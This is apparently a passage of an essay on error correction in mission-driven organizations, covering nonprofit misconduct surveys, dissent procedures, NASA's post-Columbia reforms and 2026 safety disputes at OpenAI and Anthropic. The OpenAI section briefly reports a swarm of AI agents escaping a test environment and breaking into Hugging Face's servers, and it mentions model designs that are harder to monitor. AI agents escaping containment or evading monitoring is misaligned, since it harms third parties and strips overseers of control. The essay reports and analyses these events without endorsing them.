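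These results count against a large halo effect, but they can't rule out a moderate one, because employees can only report misconduct that they notice. Suppose business employees notice all the misconduct around them, while a fifth of nonprofit employees with misconduct around them miss it because they trust their colleagues. Then 69% of nonprofit employees would have had misconduct around them (55% divided by 0.8), compared with 56% of business employees. Nonprofit employees might also have higher standards and count more things as misconduct, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. And many people who work for a nonprofit school or hospital may feel no more devoted to a cause than people at a bank.

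The Ethics Resource Center was optimistic about what nonprofits can achieve. Among employees of nonprofits with a strong ethical culture, only 17% had seen misconduct, and all of them reported it. But only 11% of the 558 employees were in this group, so "all of them" means about ten people. Employees also rated the culture themselves, and someone who has just seen a manager lie is unlikely to rate it as strong.

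*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from around the world. Nonprofits accounted for 10% of them and had the lowest median loss of any type of organization, $69,000, but they may simply have less money to steal. The figures don't show how common fraud is, and Fortune (2026) notes that there is no clear data on how fraud in nonprofits compares with fraud in companies or government agencies. ACFE also counts only fraud for personal enrichment. The malaria team's false report to its donors would not qualify if nobody on the team profited from it, so the figures leave out the dishonesty that people most easily excuse as serving a good cause.

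In the same data, tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, and 55% of tips came from employees. If staff at the malaria team's clinics were too naive to imagine a colleague stealing, the team would lose employee tips, one of the most common ways of discovering fraud. Surprise audits don't require anyone to be suspicious. The median fraud lasted 8 months in organizations that used them and 16 months in those that didn't, though organizations that hold surprise audits are probably better run in other ways too.

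### Breaking the rules for the organization

Employees of ordinary companies also do wrong on their employer's behalf, for example by hiding a fault from a customer. In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham call this unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning unethical acts that people intend to benefit their organization, its members or both. They suggest that employees who feel attached to their employer may overlook the moral side of such acts, a process they call neutralization. A member of the malaria team who leaves a bad result out of a report might see this as protecting the team and never ask whether it is dishonest.

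The evidence on how mission-driven organizations handle their own failings is mixed. In two field studies, reported in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) found that people who identified strongly with their organization were more likely to act unethically on its behalf if they also believed strongly in returning favors. The researchers thought these employees might expect a reward.

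A later meta-analysis, *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (2023), combines 31 samples of such research, with 8,861 people in total. It finds a real but weak link between identification with an employer and unethical pro-organizational behavior, with an average correlation of 0.19. If both follow a bell curve, someone who identifies with their employer more than average has about a 56% chance of also being above average in this behavior, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

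People who break rules to benefit their employer seem to act more from self-interest than from a wish to help the employer. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (Steele, Rees and Berry, 2024) compared these two explanations. The behavior should correlate with selfish traits and attitudes if the motive is mainly self-interest, and with those that reflect concern for others if it is mainly to help the employer. The average correlation was 0.33 for selfish traits and attitudes and 0.09 for those reflecting concern for others. The results supported seven of the eight predictions from the self-interest explanation and two of the eight from the other.

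This weakens the case against conviction somewhat. A scientist who hides a bad result and says she did it for the patients may sincerely believe that, but she may also have been protecting her job. Steele and colleagues accept that both motives can be present. Helping an employer is also different from helping sick children, so the correlations may differ in groups with a good cause. But someone who wants to prevent such behavior on the malaria team should probably look at who gets promoted as well as how people talk about the mission.

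### How shared values can lead to silence

Strong values can also cause trouble when leaders seem to betray them. Amy Edmondson, who developed the idea of psychological safety, and Sandra Cha found this at a small advertising agency they called Maverick. Its chief executive promoted openness, diversity, a sense of community and a lack of hierarchy. According to the blog Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), the researchers came to study creativity in teams, but the employees kept talking about values. Many said the best thing about the company was its values and the worst was that the chief executive had broken them.

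Maverick's chief executive may not have realized that he was breaking his values as employees understood them. They had applied those values to situations he had never considered, which *When Company Values Backfire* (Edmondson and Cha, 2002) calls value expansion. At a company that values community, for example, people may see a negative performance review as a betrayal. When Maverick made four long-time employees shareholders, one resentful colleague said that the company was supposed to have no hierarchy and that "everyone's on the same level". Management said the company had never been organized that way, the business magazine CFO reports. When the chief executive decided to expand the company, staff put it down to greed, according to Edmondson and Cha.

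Employees in this position rarely complain to the people at the top, so leaders often don't know how angry they are. Here somebody's mistake went uncorrected because the employees talked about it only among themselves. If the chief executive had broken his promises, he needed to hear it so that he could change, and if the employees had misunderstood him, he could have explained himself.

Maverick was one small firm, and its values were about how colleagues treat each other, not about helping humanity. But other research suggests why people with strong shared values might keep quiet. In a laboratory experiment that Burnett, Dumas and Hewlin report in *To thine own self be true*, students whose values differed from their group's pretended to agree more when they thought the leader of their discussion group had high integrity. If the same happens in research groups, the head of the malaria laboratory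 may hear fewer doubts because everyone admires her.

Pretending may then make people cynical about their organization. *Workplace Inauthenticity Increases Organizational Cynicism* reports six studies with 2,844 participants on the effects of feeling unable to be oneself at work. An article in INSEAD Knowledge explains that acting against their values threatens people's sense of being good. They could restore it by speaking up, but it is easier and safer to decide that the organization is morally worse than they are.

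A cynical employee has little reason to report a problem, because she doesn't expect anyone to fix it. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, this expectation and fear of retaliation were the two main reasons nonprofit employees in the 2007 survey stayed silent about misconduct. So a doubter on the malaria team might stay silent at first out of respect for the head of the laboratory, and later because she has lost that respect. This sequence is a guess based on separate studies, though, and nothing in the 2007 survey suggests that silence is more common in nonprofits than in businesses.

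### The mission as a standard for critics

Maverick's employees could call their chief executive a hypocrite only because he had told them his values. If the agency had declared no values, they might have resented the new shareholders, but they would have had no promise to hold him to.

A declared mission can help critics in the same way. The malaria team already says that it exists to save children, so its epidemiologist doesn't need to persuade her colleagues to share her values. She can point out that more children have died in clinics that stock the team's drug. Her colleagues may still dispute her figures, but it is harder for them to call her disloyal. Donors and journalists can also appeal to an organization's mission, as critics of AI companies often do.

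There is only indirect evidence that this happens. In the 2007 survey, nonprofit employees were more likely than those in the other two sectors to think their organization had become less ethical over the past five years, even though they had seen no more misconduct. They may have been judging their employers by a higher standard, or they may have been right about the change, since nonprofits seem to have started with less misconduct. The lower rate of retaliation in nonprofits also fits the idea that it is awkward to punish someone for defending the mission.

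A vague mission is a poor standard for judging decisions because people can call almost any decision a betrayal of it. Suppose one in ten of a leader's decisions violates the group's values. If the values are vague, staff may complain about 90% of violations but also about 60% of acceptable decisions. A complaint then raises the probability that a decision was a violation only from 10% to about 14%, and a busy leader may reasonably stop listening. If the values are specific enough that staff still complain about 90% of violations but only 10% of acceptable decisions, a complaint raises the probability to 50%. Evidence Action's promise to shut down a program that had no impact was a good standard because outsiders could tell whether the charity had kept it.

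Leaders can reduce false alarms by discussing what their values mean before a dispute arises. Adam Smith, Esq. describes the researchers' advice that leaders should openly acknowledge when two values conflict and let people argue about which comes first. It also gives their example of Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream. When the company had to restructure in 1998, senior managers flew to every site to explain why and stayed until nobody had any more questions. The malaria team could discuss in advance what it would do if its drug saved many children but harmed a few.

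Even a clear mission doesn't help people who think the mission itself is wrong. An employee of MAPS who came to doubt that MDMA would ever be a good treatment could not support her case by appealing to the goal of turning it into a medicine. She would have to appeal to a broader goal, such as helping people with post-traumatic stress disorder, and hope her colleagues cared about that more than about MDMA.

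## Procedures for dissent that have been tested

Someone who doubts her organization's mission, like the imagined MAPS employee, depends on her colleagues' willingness to listen. Organizations can reduce that dependence with procedures that create or protect dissent. These procedures have to work on people who sincerely think they are right and aren't hiding anything, so fraud controls are not enough. Researchers have tested several such procedures, some much more thoroughly than others.

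### Assigned dissent

The head of the malaria laboratory might appoint the statistician as devil's advocate and ask her to spend twenty minutes arguing that the drug will fail in the clinics, whatever she thinks. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) calls dialectical inquiry a sister technique. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also offer a rival plan, such as keeping the older drug for severe cases.

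Both techniques mainly help with the third of the five steps, telling others. The statistician's boss has told her to raise doubts, so she can do it without seeming disloyal. This should matter most on teams with little psychological safety. She also has to look for weaknesses she might otherwise have ignored.

The results are fairly encouraging. The management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, which other researchers cite as evidence that assigned dissent improves group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research both techniques beat relying on an expert without any debate. That is a weak comparison, though, and the techniques also give a discussion more structure, which may explain some of the benefit.

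The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks role-play loses most of what makes dissent useful. In an experiment published in 2001, she and two colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates. Some participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew the advocate agreed with her own argument, and others knew she disagreed with it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates.

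Even the advocate known to believe her own arguments did worse, so being assigned the role seems to have weakened them. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. In an earlier experiment of hers, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view. The malaria team could therefore come out of the exercise more confident in its drug and believe it had earned that confidence.

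Nemeth's experiments measured people's ideas, not whether a group made the right decision. For that, a different experiment is more useful.

### Real disagreement

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. In most groups, no member saw the full list. Each member knew all the good points of the weaker candidates but only two of the bad points of each. The best candidate looked worse than the others because each member knew only three of that candidate's good points and all three bad ones. These groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling what their members knew.

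The researchers asked each student for a preference before the discussion and used the answers to form groups. These were the results for the 116 groups whose members had only partial information:

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
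| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups whose members had the full information chose the best candidate. The like-minded groups collectively had the facts they needed, but they talked for only about 15 minutes and mentioned 54% of the facts, while groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. Members of one like-minded group told each other whom they preferred, found that they agreed, and ended the discussion without mentioning any facts.

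The benefit of having a dissenter who is right is large, but part of it may come from that person being a better judge, because the researchers couldn't assign people at random to prefer the best candidate. The benefit of a dissenter who is wrong is less certain. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and a similar experiment in 1985 found no benefit from disagreement.

Real disagreement seems to help most with the second step, weighing the evidence, because people have to explain their preferences and so share more of what they know. But a leader can't order people to sincerely disagree, and doubters may never join a team with a cause, or may leave it early, as in the earlier example of the drug project's hiring. The malaria team might have to invite a scientist who favors the older drug to its meetings, and keep inviting her even if she is usually wrong.

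### Committing to a test before seeing the results

A team without a doubter can still use preregistration, in which researchers record what they will measure, and often how they will analyze it, before they see any results. This limits their freedom when they weigh the evidence. It also lets outsiders check whether the team reported what it planned to measure.

If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit by luck. A researcher who believes in the drug may then sincerely decide that this outcome was the important one all along.

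Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in a public database before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

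Twelve of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to present that benefit as the main result, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

Still, Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. Theirs is a before-and-after comparison, and every registered trial was also a newer one. Ordinary medical care had improved by 2000, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Five of the earlier trials found that the treatment reduced deaths from any cause, compared with at most one of the later trials. Researchers can't easily redefine death, so if this drop isn't chance, something other than a flexible choice of outcomes probably contributed to it, perhaps changes like these.

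Results from other fields are less impressive. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs favored the drug as often as unregistered ones. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered studies had larger samples but reported positive results just as often.

Registered reports, which journals accept before the data exist, look more promising. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, they tend to report fewer positive findings, and 353 researchers who compared them with ordinary papers rated them as more rigorous. One likely reason is that reviewers hold the authors to the plan, whereas an ordinary registration may go unchecked.

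A written plan also doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. In the second MDMA trial, the protocol required staff to record every medical occurrence, but their training contradicted this. The FDA could still use the protocol to show exactly what was missing.

### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule states in advance which results will end a trial or a project. It helps with the fifth step, changing the work, because the team decides what to do before it sees any bad results that it might try to explain away.

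Statisticians also use stopping rules to prevent false positives. If researchers check a useless drug five times as the data come in and stop as soon as a result passes the usual 5% threshold, their chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Trials that allow early checks therefore set a stricter threshold for each check.

The malaria team might apply the rule to a trial of 20 patients. Before the trial, the team thinks there is a 40% chance that its drug works. If it does, each patient has a 70% chance of recovering, compared with 50% if it doesn't. As in the earlier example, the project is worth continuing only if the chance that the drug works is above 20%. By Bayes' rule, 11 recoveries would leave that chance at 21%, and 10 would lower it to 10%. So the team writes down that it will stop if 10 or fewer patients recover.

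Suppose that exactly 10 patients recover. A team that gave this result half the weight it deserves would still see a 22% chance that the drug works, and without the rule it would continue. The rule tells the team to stop based on the number of recoveries alone.

Conviction can still influence the rule. If the team had started out 80% sure that the drug works, 10 recoveries would leave it 41% sure, and its rule would be much more lenient. Someone who doubts the drug should therefore help set the numbers. Large clinical trials often have a committee of outsiders monitor the results, because outsiders have less to lose if the trial ends.

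Stopping a trial early can leave questions unanswered. Kaplan and Irvin explain in a footnote that the PREVENT trial stopped early because the treatment was working. A longer trial might have shown that the treatment also reduced deaths.

There is little direct evidence that such rules change what convinced teams do. Evidence Action's promise about programs that had no impact was a similar rule without a numerical threshold, and it seems to have helped.

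### Experiments designed by opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each side predicts. This mainly helps them weigh the evidence, because each side has to accept the test before it knows which side the result will favor.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most ambitious examples. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and its supporters place this mainly in the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it widely.

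The rival camps and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images.

Each theory had successes and failures. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that some activity in the back of the brain would last as long as the image did. It also predicted that areas there would stay synchronized, but they didn't. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found many responses there when the image appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 electrodes in that region showed both bursts.

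Supporters of integrated information theory conceded that the results did not support their prediction about synchronization, and that they might have chosen the wrong frequency range. But they thought the prediction had quite possibly failed because there were too few electrodes in the right place, and maintained that the results overall supported their theory.

Supporters of the workspace theory seem to have conceded less. The abstract of a reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, lists predictions that succeeded and doesn't mention the missing burst when the image vanished. It also argues that the experiment could not test the theory's most central predictions, because participants could clearly see every image. This objection may be right, but anyone could have made it before the data came in. The champions of both theories had endorsed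 the experiment, according to Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times.

Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the best hope was that "other people may change their minds". Both camps have at least agreed to further tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include leading supporters of each theory, sets out experiments on monkeys and mice.

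This outcome seems fairly typical. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results had favored the other side. Perhaps the losers didn't answer, since only a third of those contacted took part, or perhaps most projects ended in something like a draw. But five scholars complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

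Most of them also thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. If the malaria team designed its next audit with a critic of the drug, they might not persuade each other, but a health ministry would have a much better basis for choosing between the drugs.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

Evidence doesn't help if the person in charge never takes it seriously. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch 16 days earlier. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage, but managers never obtained them.

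The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) judged that shuttle managers and engineers had been "clearly overconfident". Engineers who were worried about the foam had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. Nobody could prove either without pictures of the shuttle, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. The engineers had noticed the problem and reported it, but error correction failed at the fourth step, which is being taken seriously. The managers didn't want to harm the crew, but foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster, and they had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

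The Board recommended an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by Warwick. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly so that shuttle managers could not use its budget to pressure it.

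NASA adopted much of this, but not exactly as the Board described. BTW Media reports that the agency created independent engineering capacity and resumed flights in July 2005. A review group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations the Board wanted completed before the next flight. The shuttle *Discovery* shed a large piece of foam on that first flight, and NASA paused for another redesign. It later spread technical authority across its field centers, where the people who hold it report separately from the projects they check.

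Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against flying until engineers had dealt with another foam risk. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. Independence had helped their concerns reach the agency's leadership in a form that required an answer, which had not happened in 2003, but it did not give them the power to stop the launch.

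The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence of whether the reforms worked. It flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it had lost only two crews in its first 113 missions. Even if the risk had not changed, there was about a 68% chance that all 22 would return safely.

### Which procedures depend on goodwill

These procedures differ in how much they require of people who are already convinced.

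| Procedure | Main step it helps | What convinced members still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Telling others | Take a scripted objection seriously |
| Real dissenter | Weighing the evidence | Invite her, listen to her and keep her |
| Preregistration | Weighing the evidence | Follow the plan, unless outsiders enforce it |
| Stopping rule | Changing the work | Set an honest threshold, and obey it unless outsiders apply it |
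| Adversarial collaboration | Weighing the evidence | Agree to a fair test; onlookers can judge the result |
| Independent authority | Being taken seriously | Very little, if it can block a decision |

A devil's advocate depends most on goodwill, because her colleagues can listen to her objections and change nothing. A real dissenter is harder to ignore, but colleagues can stop inviting her. Adversarial collaboration needs goodwill at the start, when both sides agree on the test, but much less afterwards, because other people can read the results even if neither side concedes. Preregistration and stopping rules also need goodwill mainly at the start, provided that somebody outside the team makes sure it follows them.

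Of these procedures, an independent authority with veto power depends least on the goodwill of the people it checks. It still depends on whoever appoints it and has the power to overrule it, which Griffin used. Its members may also share the conviction. Engineers who have devoted their careers to spaceflight want the shuttle to fly, and that hope can still bias their judgment when a separate budget protects them from pressure.

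The best choice also depends on which step is weakest. The group in the earlier example fixes only 39% of its errors because it weighs evidence poorly. A devil's advocate who made its members almost certain to report problems would raise that only to 43%, while a strict advance commitment that made them as good at weighing evidence as at the other steps would raise it to 59%.

Somebody has to persuade the team to adopt such a commitment before the results arrive. Members who are sure the drug works will expect it to pass the test, so they have little reason to refuse.

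## Disputes over safety inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both say they work for everyone's benefit. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes Anthropic's company page on making "decisions that maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". Both companies employ many people who think AI could be catastrophic, and in 2026 some of them publicly accused their employers of handling the danger badly.

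Anthropic began with a dispute of this kind. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, now the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their departure probably left OpenAI with fewer critics, and it gave Anthropic a founding team that already agreed about the danger.

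In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, so that people can follow how a model reasons. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that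 a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI fired all three researchers, and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on October 1. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A day later, Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

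The researchers answered on October 8 with a public letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but did not disclose its specific reasons.

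In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies at the time, but that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was still working out its rules. They say Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

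Wang says OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT failed to do so, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox alongside her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

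The three also deny a rumor that they were behind a September article in *The Information* about new model designs that are harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Another rumor concerned a memo to the board. OpenAI had never raised that rumor with them.

### What remains in dispute

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI cites "clear policies", while the letter mostly cites the working norms of the time. An employee can follow her team's normal practice and still break a written rule, as staff in the MDMA trials did. If that happened here, OpenAI could be right about the violations even if the researchers are right that nobody had treated such conduct as wrong before.

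The accounts conflict about motive. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the investigation. To judge between these accounts, an outsider would need to see what the three shared and which rules applied at the time. Employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it has something to hide.

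Sincere conviction could have distorted either side's judgment. Researchers who believe that outside scrutiny may prevent a catastrophe could come to see a confidentiality rule as a mere obstacle, and leaders who believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI succeeds could come to see employees who share too much as a danger to the mission. Neither necessarily happened, and an ordinary disagreement about confidentiality could have ended the same way.

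The dispute is about the third step, telling others, particularly people outside the company. The researchers argue that the dismissals will also make colleagues afraid to speak up internally. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because employees who don't know what the three did can't tell what is safe to do. If fear halved the share of recognized problems that people report, from 90% to 45%, the group in the earlier example would fix about 30% of its errors instead of 59%. The researchers therefore ask OpenAI in their letter to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. That would help whichever side is right, and it wouldn't require OpenAI to admit fault.

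Its other two recommendations are that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company and that it not develop anything that would make its models even harder to monitor.

### Loyal critics and a popular petition

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives", say they acted in line with it, and urge former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. They end with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line that hundreds of employees posted in 2023 when the board briefly removed Altman. The letter resembles the dissent that the normative conflict model predicts from strongly attached members. But Korbak and colleagues wrote it after losing their jobs, when they had good reason to present themselves as loyal.

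The letter also credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) then made popular. The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to the letter, 394 of the petition's 1,171 signatories from across the industry were OpenAI employees.

So many signatures show that concern about the speed of AI development was widespread at OpenAI and that employees could express it openly. They are much weaker evidence that employees felt free to criticize OpenAI itself. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked governments to act and didn't accuse any company of wrongdoing. Signing alongside him carried none of the risk an employee would take by giving an outside investigator embarrassing information about the company.

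### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X on September 8, about three weeks before the OpenAI dismissals became public. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

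Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to lead it to cut corners later. He did not accuse the company of hiding a particular mistake, though he had been there for only four months and may not have seen much. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so money is an unlikely motive, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

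In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, people inside the companies had recognized the danger but were describing it to the public in milder terms.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed Coxon the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both posts. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that two more Anthropic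 researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

At many companies, a senior employee who wrote this would expect trouble. Hubinger's reply suggests that people at Anthropic can openly discuss the danger of AI, so it isn't the kind of taboo question Tetlock studied. But the company was founded on fear of that danger, so saying AI is dangerous affirms what the group believes. An employee who thought the danger was exaggerated, or that Anthropic was making it worse, might find it harder to say so.

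The agreement is also weaker evidence about the danger than it appears. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so people who feared AI were more likely to join. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and blames it on the atmosphere inside the companies. Ridicule doesn't disprove or confirm the claim, and people who work on these systems every day know things that outsiders don't. But as Hamiel's complaint suggests, a group's shared mistake could be too much fear as well as too little.

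### Dario Amodei's reply

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He said "We need to slow down" in a television interview the next day (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). According to paddo, he also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

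Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that the situation might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called for coordination among companies and then among governments.

The timing of the essay is poor evidence that Coxon prompted it. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. Both predate the resignation, as does the petition, and a plan this detailed probably took more than four days to write.

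The essay does show Amodei changing his position in response to evidence. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He later came to think that an additional year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He reconsidered how fast to build the technology, but he still thought Anthropic should build it.

At the end of November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself and describes first steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic would also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the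 legal waiting period to last 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day delay is absurdly short. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. The real delay may be even shorter, because the pledge covers only the new model. If the new model would double the speed of research, researchers could do seven days' worth of its work in 14 days with the old one, so the pledge would delay them by only a week. The six-week delay is more substantial.

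### Did correction fail at Anthropic?

Coxon complained about the fifth step, changing the work. He told others, and senior people took him seriously, at least in what they said. Anthropic then changed its plans somewhat but kept building more powerful models.

On the first reading, correction failed. The company's leaders accept that their work could kill everyone and that they lack a plan to prevent it, but they carry on because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Coxon wrote in one of his posts that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This belief resembles the moral superiority described in research on the NGO halo, and years of devotion to the project would make it harder to give up. paddo takes roughly this view and writes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That judgment was too harsh after November, and perhaps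 earlier.

On the second reading, leaders listened to the objection and had reasons for rejecting part of it, so not doing what a critic wanted doesn't show that they ignored him. Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible, that it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that AI's benefits are too great to give up. He also thinks Anthropic makes the whole industry safer, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers.

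The main disagreement is over what would happen without Anthropic. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race. Anthropic should stay if its withdrawal would leave the field to more careless companies and raise the chance to 12%, but it should withdraw if doing so would slow the race and lower the chance to 9%. Coxon and Hubinger could therefore agree completely about the danger even though one resigned and the other stayed.

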